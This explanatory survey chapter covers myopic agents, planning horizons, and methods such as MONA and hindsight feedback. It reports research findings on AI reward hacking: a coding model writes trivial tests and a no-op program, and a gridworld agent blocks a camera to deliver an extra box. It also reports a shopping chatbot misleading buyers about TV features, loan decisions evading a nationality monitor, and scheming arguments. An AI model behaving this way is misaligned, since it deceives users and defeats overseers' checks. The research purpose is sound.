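An incomplete objective can also prevent an agent from doing its own task, even if its model contains the information it needs. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tested a planner in TwoRoom, a simulated environment with two rooms separated by a wall with a door. The planner's world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, turned each image of the environment into a list of 192 numbers. The planner used this model to predict the next 25 steps under many possible plans, and searched for the plan whose final list was closest to the list for the goal.

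The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away, but only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Unreliable long-range predictions probably don't explain the drop, because the planner never used predictions beyond 25 steps, and even 75 steps ahead, the model's error was only 19% as large as the error from assuming that nothing moved.

The fault was in the objective. The distance between two lists increased with the real distance between two positions until the positions were about 80 units apart, then leveled off, and began to fall beyond about 120 units. An agent far from its goal could therefore improve its score by moving further away. Of the 37 failures on distant goals, 26 ended with the agent further from the goal than when it started.

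The lists already contained the information the planner needed. Singh fitted a simple formula that recovered the agent's position from the 192 numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.992, where 1 is perfect). He then kept the same model and replaced only the objective. One new objective was the distance between the recovered positions, and another was a learned estimate of the number of steps from one image to the other.

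| Planner's objective | Success with goals 25 steps away | Success with goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between lists | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 92% | 88% |
| Learned estimate of steps | 98% | 98% |

The estimate of steps probably worked best because it reflected the effect of the wall. For pairs of positions that were equally far apart, it was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them. The distance between recovered positions doesn't depend on the wall, and the distance between lists was 4% lower for pairs on opposite sides.

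The agent's position was therefore a visible feature that the objective failed to use properly. The experiment varied the distance to the goal, but the planner always looked 25 steps ahead. The results are evidence about longer tasks, and don't show that looking further ahead makes a bad objective more harmful.

Even with a better objective, the accuracy of the world model matters. Singh repeated the test with the weights released by the model's original developers, which gave less accurate predictions. With distant goals, the original objective succeeded 14% of the time and the distance between recovered positions 70%, but a version of the learned estimate succeeded only 34% of the time because the imagined states it had to judge differed too much from real ones. All of these results come from one simple environment, with 50 attempts per test and a single training run for each model. Even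 so, they show that a flawed objective can look sound on short tasks. With goals 25 steps away, the flawed objective came within four percentage points of the best one.

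## How do short-sighted agents fail when delayed effects are left out?

A short planning horizon can do as much harm as a missing feature, even when the reward and the model are complete. Suppose an agent can gain 1 point now by skipping maintenance, but this will make a machine break down k steps later. The agent's model predicts the breakdown, and its reward includes the loss. But the agent discounts that loss by a factor of γ per step, so it skips the maintenance unless it would lose more than 1/γᵏ points from the breakdown.

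| Discount factor γ | Cost needed if the breakdown is 10 steps away | Cost needed if it is 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cost is large enough | No cost is large enough |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | About a quadrillion |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 194 |
| 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.65 |

Better sensors wouldn't help the agent with γ = 0, because it already predicts the breakdown and gives it no weight. A larger penalty for the breakdown works only if γ is above 0, and after a long delay it may have to be extremely large. Penalizing the agent when it skips the maintenance is more practical. A penalty of just over 1 point would then change its choice at every γ, much as a small penalty on each fast step would protect the machine in Case B. But whoever sets the penalty has to predict the breakdown and judge how bad it would be, and that person can be short-sighted too.

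### Short-sighted agents and short-sighted judges

A judge is the person or program that supplies the agent's reward. Suppose a car owner judges a garage by rating it on the day of the service and never revises the rating. If the brakes fail six months later, the rating stays the same. The failure is an unrewarded feature, so an agent with γ = 0.99 ignores it as completely as an agent with γ = 0. Raising γ helps a short-sighted agent only if its reward includes the later harm. If the judge is short-sighted, the judge has to wait longer before rating or forecast later effects better.

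Most people try to look ahead when they rate advice, and rate it highly if they expect it to work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the advice itself shapes this expectation. A chatbot that convinces a customer that a television will suit her gets a good rating whether or not the television actually suits her.

To test this, they trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot had a table of prices and features, which the shopper could learn only by asking. A larger language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. The chatbot trained on 10,000 of these comparisons. With immediate feedback, the shopper judged the conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulated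 the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, and the shopper judged afterward.

The researchers scored real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the shopper paid. They put satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with the PPO algorithm:

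| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

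Even the small model's less accurate simulations helped. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot can still influence which product the shopper buys, but it can't make an unsuitable product look suitable afterward.

They then tested two chatbots with 200 real people, who rated the service both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

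| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a test that stopped there would have missed the difference.

How long a judge needs to wait depends on how much the user cares about later effects. Liang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error when a judge compares two policies after seeing N further steps of outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is γᴺ⁺¹/(1−γ), where γ is the user's discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 when the judge sees no further steps to 0.05 after 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 99 to 60 over the same 50 steps.

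The judge in these experiments waited only for the result of a single purchase, so the experiments don't test harms that build up over months, such as dependence on the chatbot. Feedback on outcomes can also restore an agent's incentive to attempt multi-step reward hacking.

### Why immediate signals may crowd out later ones

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) discuss the slower harms. People increasingly ask chatbots for help with relationships and hard decisions, where the effects of advice may take weeks to appear. Companies rarely measure these effects, and training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful.

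Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate each of the 20 messages in a conversation, but only one user in a hundred answers a survey a month later. The company then has 2,000 ratings for every survey answer. It also can't tell from a survey answer which of the 20 messages helped or hurt, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that training this way produces chatbots that are very good at winning immediate approval, while the user's long-term well-being is not measured. Single-session tests would miss the harm, because it comes from many small nudges.

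The argument is based on reasoning and cited research, without a new experiment. The shopping experiments support part of it, since training on immediate ratings reduced real benefit. But those experiments replaced one kind of feedback with the other, so they didn't test the situation the argument is about, in which a company trains on both and has far more immediate ratings than delayed ones.

Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate ratings work well when people can judge success at once, such as whether code runs. For personal advice, they want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress toward the user's goals.

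### Traps at the first step

Agents can also be short-sighted in how they choose each action. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that answer questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how people, places and things relate. Every question had at least one path to the answer, and the agent had access to the available moves and where they led, so any failure came from how the agent chose its moves, not from an unseen feature.

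The researchers compared three main strategies:

- **Single step** takes the move with the best immediate score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- **Lookahead** simulates two steps for each possible move and adds up the scores.

They also identified "myopic traps", first moves that have some of the best immediate scores but leave the answer out of reach, or much further away than another move would.

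| Strategy | Fell into a trap on the first move | Reached the answer after a first error | Accuracy on questions needing 1–2 steps (WebQSP) | Accuracy on questions typically needing 2–4 steps (CWQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 78.2% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 81.8% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 84.7% | 66.5% |

Beam search fell into more traps than the single-step strategy because it ranks its paths by the same kind of immediate score. It was still more accurate overall, probably because keeping several paths gave it more chances to recover.

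Wang and colleagues grouped the questions by the number of steps required. Accuracy fell as that number rose, quickly for the single-step strategy and beam search, and more slowly for lookahead. The averages for the two question sets don't show this pattern, since lookahead's advantage over the single-step strategy was 6.5 percentage points on the shorter questions and 6.7 on the longer ones.

The first move seems to explain most of the difference between strategies. When the researchers forced every agent to start with a correct move, the strategies did equally well, and when they forced every agent into a trap, all failed.

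Looking two steps ahead can't prevent every such failure. In a task of H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead can miss as many as (H−1)/(k+1) full-size rewards, rounded down. For a 31-step task, that is 10 rewards with a two-step lookahead, 5 with a five-step lookahead, and 1 even with a 29-step lookahead. In this worst case, each reward lies just beyond what the agent can see.

Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is different from planning and can't replace it. Their main experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the researchers imposed the rule of choosing by immediate score, and a language model can also consider later steps in the text it writes before acting. In a separate test in a simulated household, an ordinary step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of tasks. The researchers' best planner completed 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning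 to think before acting completed 77.4%.

### When a short horizon favors risk

An agent that can run out of resources has another reason to behave differently over short horizons. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who gave the example of the AI assistant that ignores losses beyond its budget, also consider what happens when an agent plans for fewer rounds than the person it works for cares about.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent starts with $1 and has to stop if it runs out of money. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin pays nothing on average to someone who has to cover its losses, but an agent with $1 can lose only that dollar.

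If the agent plans for one round, it chooses gold, which leaves it with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, while silver leaves it with $2. If it plans for ten rounds, it chooses silver, because choosing silver every time leaves it with $11, while starting with gold leaves it with an average of $10. Gold gives it a 50% chance of having $11 after the first round, which nine silver flips then raise to $20. The table gives the average final amount if the agent plays every later round as well as possible.

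| Rounds the agent plans for | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

A slightly longer horizon doesn't always make the agent more cautious. The two coins are equally good over two rounds, but gold is better again over three.

Suppose the owner wants the best result over ten rounds, but the agent plans only one round at a time. It flips gold first and, if it wins, chooses silver from then on. The owner ends up with $10 on average instead of $11, and has a 50% chance of ending with nothing. If the owner also has to pay the rest of a lost bet, losing the first flip leaves a debt of $9 and the average falls to $5.50, so the agent's short horizon costs the owner $5.50 instead of $1.

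Raising the gold coin's loss to $1,000 wouldn't change the agent's choice, because the agent would still lose only its own dollar. The owner could make silver more attractive, but an agent planning one round would choose it only if it paid more than $4.50. The owner could also lengthen the agent's horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly inversely proportional to how much the safer action improves the chance of survival, so if the improvement is small, the horizon may have to be very long. In one of their calculations, the agent gave up the risky action only when its horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

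The researchers also tried the coin game on five language models available in 2025. All five chose silver when the game had ten rounds. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose gold if the prompt told them to take as long as they needed, but silver if it told them to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in the three-round game too. More calculation led to the riskier choice, though the researchers present these few trials only as an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models, solved the three-round game by working backward from the last round, which is further evidence that a model's reasoning can include planning.

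### Is a longer horizon the cure?

Maass and Janzen (2026) predicted in *Completion vs Optimality* that training agents on longer stretches of experience, so that they take later effects into account, could make them do more harm if the training used a poorly designed penalty. Their experiments supported the prediction.

One simulation covers a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65. Each year, the agent divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work. Laying blocks pays best but does the most damage to the knees. This damage is an unseen feature. The agent receives only a pain signal, which isn't informative until the damage is serious. The career ends early if the agent spends less than 15% of its time laying blocks, averaged over five years.

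Agents trained under these rules left the job at an average age of 27.8. A second group trained without the early exit. These agents instead lost 1 point for each year below the 15% limit and kept training past the point where their careers would have ended. When Maass and Janzen tested this group under the real rules, its careers ended even earlier, at an average age of 24.7. Half of these agents left at 21, the earliest age the early-exit rule could apply. In a similar simulation of a basketball player's career, the average exit age fell from 22.6 to 21.2.

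Maass and Janzen say that under the fine, the agent's best choice was to lay no blocks. That doesn't fit the numbers they give for the bricklayer. An agent can earn at most 1 point a year, so one that pays the fine every year finishes with zero at best, while one that stays above the limit can earn a positive total. It seems more likely that the agents failed to learn the better policy. The fine is the same whether block-laying takes up 14% of the agent's time or none of it, so an agent far below the limit still pays the full fine if it does slightly more.

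The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the second group had a different penalty and training method as well as longer experience. Both groups had a discount factor of 1, so the experiment changed how much of the future the agents experienced in training but not how much weight they gave it.

Restricting the agents' choices worked better. When the researchers fixed how the agents divided their time and let them choose only their effort, all ten reached 65. They did so whether training covered 13, 20, 30 or 49 years of the career, and also when the early-exit rule stayed in force during training.

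Even with 49 years of training, the agent worked too hard at the start in eight of the ten runs, beginning at full effort. In those runs, the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, ended at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is undamaged. An exact planner that worked backward from retirement kept it at 0.79. Agents that fell into the same pattern after only 13 years of training also ended at 0.52.

With γ = 1, rewards at the end of these agents' careers counted as much as rewards at the beginning, but the agents settled on full effort within the first 1% of training. Maass and Janzen attribute this to the undamaged starting state, in which extra effort raises earnings immediately and damage doesn't yet reduce them. When training started with a bias toward low effort, four of the ten agents avoided the pattern, compared with two before.

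## Does training agents to be short-sighted prevent the harm?

If an agent must be patient to invest in the polluting workshop of Case A, designers could try training short-sighted agents instead. But an agent with γ = 0 wouldn't even start pushing a box across a living room. To be useful, a short-sighted agent usually needs foresight from another source, and the proposals differ mainly in what that source is.

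### From a cutoff to an overseer's forecast

The simplest proposal is to shorten the agent's planning horizon without adding foresight from another source. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes a planner that runs indefinitely but considers only the next N steps when choosing each action. He expects three benefits. The planner won't develop new capabilities that would increase its reward only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier to interpret. Mistakes in the part of its reward that concerns the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight such a system, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

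Choosing N can be hard, as the workshop example shows. Suppose the planner adds up the next N rewards without discounting and makes each choice once, as before. It looks after the machine in Case B only if N is at least 5. In Case A, it builds the polluting workshop if N is at least 7, and building and working are tied at N = 6. Only N = 5 reliably gives the right choice in both cases. Holtman's second benefit also has the usual drawback of a cutoff, since the planner ignores correct rewards beyond step N as well as mistaken ones.

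Another line of work gets the foresight from an overseer, the person or program that judges the agent's actions. Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014, and Farquhar and colleagues describe their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), as a way to formalize and test a similar idea.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, whereas MONA looks for a policy that maximizes, at each step, only

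r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the present step, and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer could be a person, a formula or another AI model. Because approval is given during training, the overseer could also be a research team that takes weeks to judge an action. But the overseer must not wait to see what the action leads to, because later rewards would affect training again.

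In Case A, the first step of building earns nothing, while Work earns 1. If the overseer sees no use for a bigger workshop, building gets no approval, and the agent works even if it knows that building would double its output.

### Why the agent has no reason to prepare an exploit

Farquhar and colleagues prove this point about incentives with a causal influence diagram, a diagram with arrows from a decision to everything it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward its objective.

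In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the states that follow, and each of those states affects a reward that counts toward the action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control them all. In MONA, later rewards don't count toward the present action, so this incentive doesn't extend past the present step. The agent may know how to prepare an exploit, but training doesn't reward it for doing so.

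The proof leaves one incentive in place. The agent still optimizes for the approval reward, so it gains if it can make a human overseer think an action will turn out well.

### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues first tried MONA on a two-step coding task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program to pass those tests. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the program's score was mostly the share of tests it passed. Neither score depended on whether the tests covered enough different cases, so test coverage was an unrewarded feature.

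The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, but the program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Over the two steps, the model earns 0.8 points with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. In MONA, the first step earns 0.1 either way, so the model isn't rewarded for making the second step easier.

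After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating in this way. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote ten copies of one test, which used a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured reward but worse results on a separate set of good tests. The exploit came up during training with both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

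This comparison isolates the effect of the optimization horizon, because the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward influenced the first step. But it tested only horizons of one and two steps. The starting point was also artificial, because the model already coded so well that the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA's reward was the same for thorough and trivial tests, so the model's habit of writing varied tests presumably came from its earlier training.

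In another two-step experiment, a language model handled loan applications. Ordinary training made its decisions depend on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but training with MONA did not.

Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step exploit. Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices, and they expected ordinary training to produce this arrangement. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on normal bidding, as did agents trained with MONA. The researchers suspect that their learning setup was at fault, and they left these auctions out of the main results. Those results therefore cover only cases where ordinary training was already known to go wrong, so they show that MONA can help but not how often agents would need it.

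### Sweeping the horizon in a gridworld

The third experiment used a 4×4 gridworld, which allowed a much wider range of horizons. The grid contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. People want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

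The true reward subtracts a point for the second box, but the proxy reward adds one. Blocking the camera therefore raises the proxy reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that counts every future reward will block the camera whenever it can.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimization horizon from 1 step to 50. They based the approval reward on how valuable each situation would be to an agent that does the job as intended. With this ideal approval, training with a one-step horizon produced the desired behavior, while longer horizons made cheating more likely.

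When random noise was added to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight, the agent tended to fail the task at short horizons, deliver one box at intermediate horizons, and block the camera at long ones.

Noise in the approval narrows the range of safe horizons by raising its lower end. Most moves earn nothing and cost 0.01 points, so an agent with a one-step horizon depends almost entirely on approval to choose its moves. If noise makes a useless move look better than a push toward the hole, the agent makes the useless move. A longer horizon lets it count the actual point for delivering a box, which can outweigh the noise, but looking further ahead also lets it count the second box's point. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

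With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval. Approval mainly makes the agent competent, while the short horizon removes the incentive to cheat, but bad approval can make the agent both less competent and more likely to cheat.

The researchers also varied the difficulty of the exploit by requiring one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer its horizon could be before it cheated. As with the building time in the workshop, a designer who doesn't know how many steps the exploit takes can't tell how long a horizon is safe.

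A shorter horizon doesn't always lower the reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91, because the best immediate choice is also the best choice overall. An agent can also complete an exploit longer than its horizon by accident, if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded themselves. In Case A, a construction grant worth slightly more than 1 point per step would lead even an agent with γ = 0 to build. Because of these possibilities, there is no simple proof that an agent with an M-step horizon is safe from exploits longer than M steps. Farquhar and colleagues think that such accidents are far less dangerous than deliberate searches for exploits.

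### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could let events play out instead of forecasting them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the job after the trained model's first step, and used the resulting score as approval. The training was still myopic, but the decisions came to depend on nationality again. Although the trained model couldn't gain from preparing an exploit for its own later step, it could still raise its score by preparing one for the fixed copy to use.

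This is a drawback of hindsight feedback, even though it made the shopping chatbots more helpful. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forecasts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Requires the overseer to see why the action helps |
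| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high score without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task after the agent's action and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
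| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and uses the result | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method. Every method ranked below it gives up some safety in exchange for better information about the consequences of actions. Farquhar and colleagues leave measuring that trade-off in realistic settings to later work.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began work on this in the gridworld. He first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. He then used two simple trained classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the exploit. He replaced the ideal approval with the difference between these probabilities.

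| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, original data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original training runs, so they don't show that new runs would give the same result. The third row is hard to interpret because Heath trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly did one run per setting. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the more complicated exploit. As Heath points out, the learned approval may also have been too weak to teach the agent anything, in which case we can't conclude much about MONA from the absence of cheating.

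One of the classifiers behind the learned approval had also learned what the exploit looked like, an advantage that real overseers may not have. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize exploits. A better test would train the overseer only on ordinary attempts at the task and then train the agent long enough to become competent.

### What a one-step horizon leaves unsolved

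MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as a chatbot's flattery. In the coding task, the model could still cheat in the second step by writing a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can usually detect one-step exploits more easily than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

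That advice becomes harder to follow as agents become more capable, because a horizon that is short enough for one agent may be too long for a more capable one. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so writing an entire program can be one step. A faster agent can also do more in the same number of steps. If a more capable agent could build the workshop in Case A in one step instead of three, it would build once its effective horizon passed 2 steps, rather than about 4.85.

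Short-sighted training can also make an agent less capable. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would not have approved of it, so MONA would probably not have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues see this as capability given up for safety, because an overseer who can't understand a strategy also can't tell whether it is brilliant or harmful.

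An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager would need ten hours to finish a job, or seven with a part that takes an hour to order. The manager wouldn't think of ordering the part but can tell that having it would help. An agent that chooses its actions using the manager's estimates orders the part, and the job takes eight hours in total. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval for each action equals the overseer's exact expected future reward after that action, the agent earns at least as much as the overseer would.

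The researchers didn't recommend the method for the AI systems that existed when they published it in 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warned that ordinary training against a monitor may teach an agent to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

The most important limitation is that the overseer's forecast can also leave things out. Suppose the overseer in Case A understands the benefits of a bigger workshop and forecasts output with a discount factor of 0.99, but forgets about the waste. Building earns nothing in the first step and gets an approval of 194, while working earns 1 and gets an approval of 99, so the agent builds even though its own γ is 0. If the overseer includes the waste, the value of building falls to about −291, and the agent works.

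So MONA protects the river unless the overseer sees the benefits of building but doesn't foresee the waste. That mistake is plausible because the benefits of a plan are usually the reason someone proposes it, while predicting its side effects may be nobody's job.

### The debate over myopic training

Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety, a criticism that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

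One of his objections is that myopic training makes the supervisor's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can yet tell whether it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the supervisor can wait and reward the agent if a helpful answer arrives. The training procedure then assigns some of the credit to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email immediately. To train an agent on a whole task this way, the supervisor has to predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use, and may need to be more intelligent than the agent to do so.

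Another objection is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Ngo points out that a long-horizon agent would make the same choices as the myopic one if its reward were

M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

For example, Work in Case A has a total value of 100 at every step when γ = 0.99. An overseer could give a myopic agent this value as its entire score for each step. The formula turns that score back into a reward of 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 per step, which is the original output.

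By the same reasoning, if the overseer perfectly forecasts the long-term value of every action, a one-step agent trained on those forecasts behaves just like the long-horizon agent it replaced. Farquhar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for MONA and present it as good news, because it means that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. But if the forecasts are perfect for a reward that omits the river, the short-sighted agent will pollute the river just as the long-horizon agent would. Any gain in safety has to come from a difference between the overseer's forecasts and the values that ordinary training would find.

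Ngo doubts that the difference helps. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that will influence its supervisor. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may influence the supervisor too. If it is less detailed, the supervisor may not be able to train an agent for demanding work such as building a rocket, where the choice of a bolt may matter months later.

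Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, gave the main reply. He agreed that forecasting is a burden and that perfect approval would be equivalent to a perfect reward. But he defended myopic training on the grounds that people make mistakes in both, and that small mistakes in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, while small mistakes in approval probably won't. In one case, an agent in a boat-racing game went around in circles to collect points. A person judging its actions would not have approved of another lap.

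The claim can't be true of every small mistake. Once Marklund and colleagues' agent has reached the means, it can either stay there or move on to an end worth 1,000 points. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring anything after the end, moving on now is worth about 989 points, while waiting one step and then moving on is worth about 978. If the overseer overrates waiting by slightly more than 11 points, about 1% of the value of moving on now, the agent waits. If the overseer makes the same mistake at every step, the agent never moves on.

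If every reward is wrong by at most ε, an agent that maximizes the total loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The worst-case limit is the same for an agent that follows approval one step at a time, if every long-term value given as approval is wrong by at most ε. Small errors in approval can add up because the agent may act on one at every step.

Shah's reply therefore assumes that people make less harmful kinds of mistakes when they judge actions than when they write rewards. That seems plausible when a person is watching, because someone who saw the agent wait for the hundredth time would probably stop approving, whereas a fixed reward formula would keep rewarding the wait. The assumption is less plausible if the overseer is an AI model that makes the same error every time, or if each action looks reasonable by itself.

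Ngo answered that an attentive supervisor could also correct a reward. Suppose an agent's task is to collect berries, and the supervisor approves of whatever seems likely to produce more of them. The agent then gets approval for acquiring money and influence, because those help it collect berries. A supervisor who would notice this and disapprove could also have given a negative reward. Ngo and Shah came to agree that their main disagreement was over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, particularly with AI assistance that made the supervisor more capable than the agent.

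The later experiments partly support each view. In the coding task, training on a score that ignored coverage still produced a competent programmer, which is evidence against the idea that only a very accurate forecast can do so. But the task had just two steps, and the model could already program. The best gridworld results depended on approval computed from the intended solution, and the loan experiment confirmed that the exploit can return when the overseer relies on outcomes.

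### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

Both sides of that debate accepted that myopic training may not produce a myopic agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls the property people want "myopic cognition", meaning that the agent doesn't weigh later consequences when it decides. Training controls which actions get reinforced but doesn't directly control the reasoning that leads to them.

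The agent may need to plan to earn approval. If an overseer approves of chess moves that are likely to win, the agent can score well by working out what will happen many moves later. Its reward arrives immediately, but it has learned to look ahead, and it might use that ability for something else.

Developers also can't tell from an agent's rewards which goal it has if several goals lead to the same behavior. Suppose one agent wants to produce as much as possible today, and another wants to produce as much as possible over the next year. If both would do the same work on every day of training, they receive the same rewards, so training doesn't favor the first. They would act differently only when they could give up some of today's output to produce more later.

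In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will pretend to be aligned during training in order to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about what happens after an episode ends. He includes training that uses short episodes to encourage long-term optimization. MONA appears to fit that description when the approval rewards progress toward a distant goal, so it might remove one incentive for long-term planning while still encouraging long-term goals. Nobody has measured how strongly it encourages them.

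An agent can also acquire long-term aims before myopic training begins. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people making plans. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a character, the model may pursue exploits that fit the character even though MONA doesn't reward them.

In a gridworld experiment, MONA removed an exploit that an agent had already learned. The agent, a neural network, always blocked the camera before its training continued with MONA. It then stopped blocking the camera and learned to deliver one box, in about as many training steps as a network trained from scratch. This agent cheated during training, where the approval reward could favor the intended behavior. If an agent behaved well throughout training and planned to cheat only afterward, there would be no cheating for the rewards to correct.

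## Do language-model agents go wrong more often on longer tasks?

Language-model agents are finishing longer and longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time-horizon measurements, adding tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

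*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how far ahead the model plans. A model could have the same time horizon whether it finished a ten-hour job by planning all of it in advance or by choosing one sensible step after another.

The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

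The times measured for people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a consistent error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon would become about 4 or 23 hours. These errors hardly affected the rate at which horizons double.

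Models do less well on messier work. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

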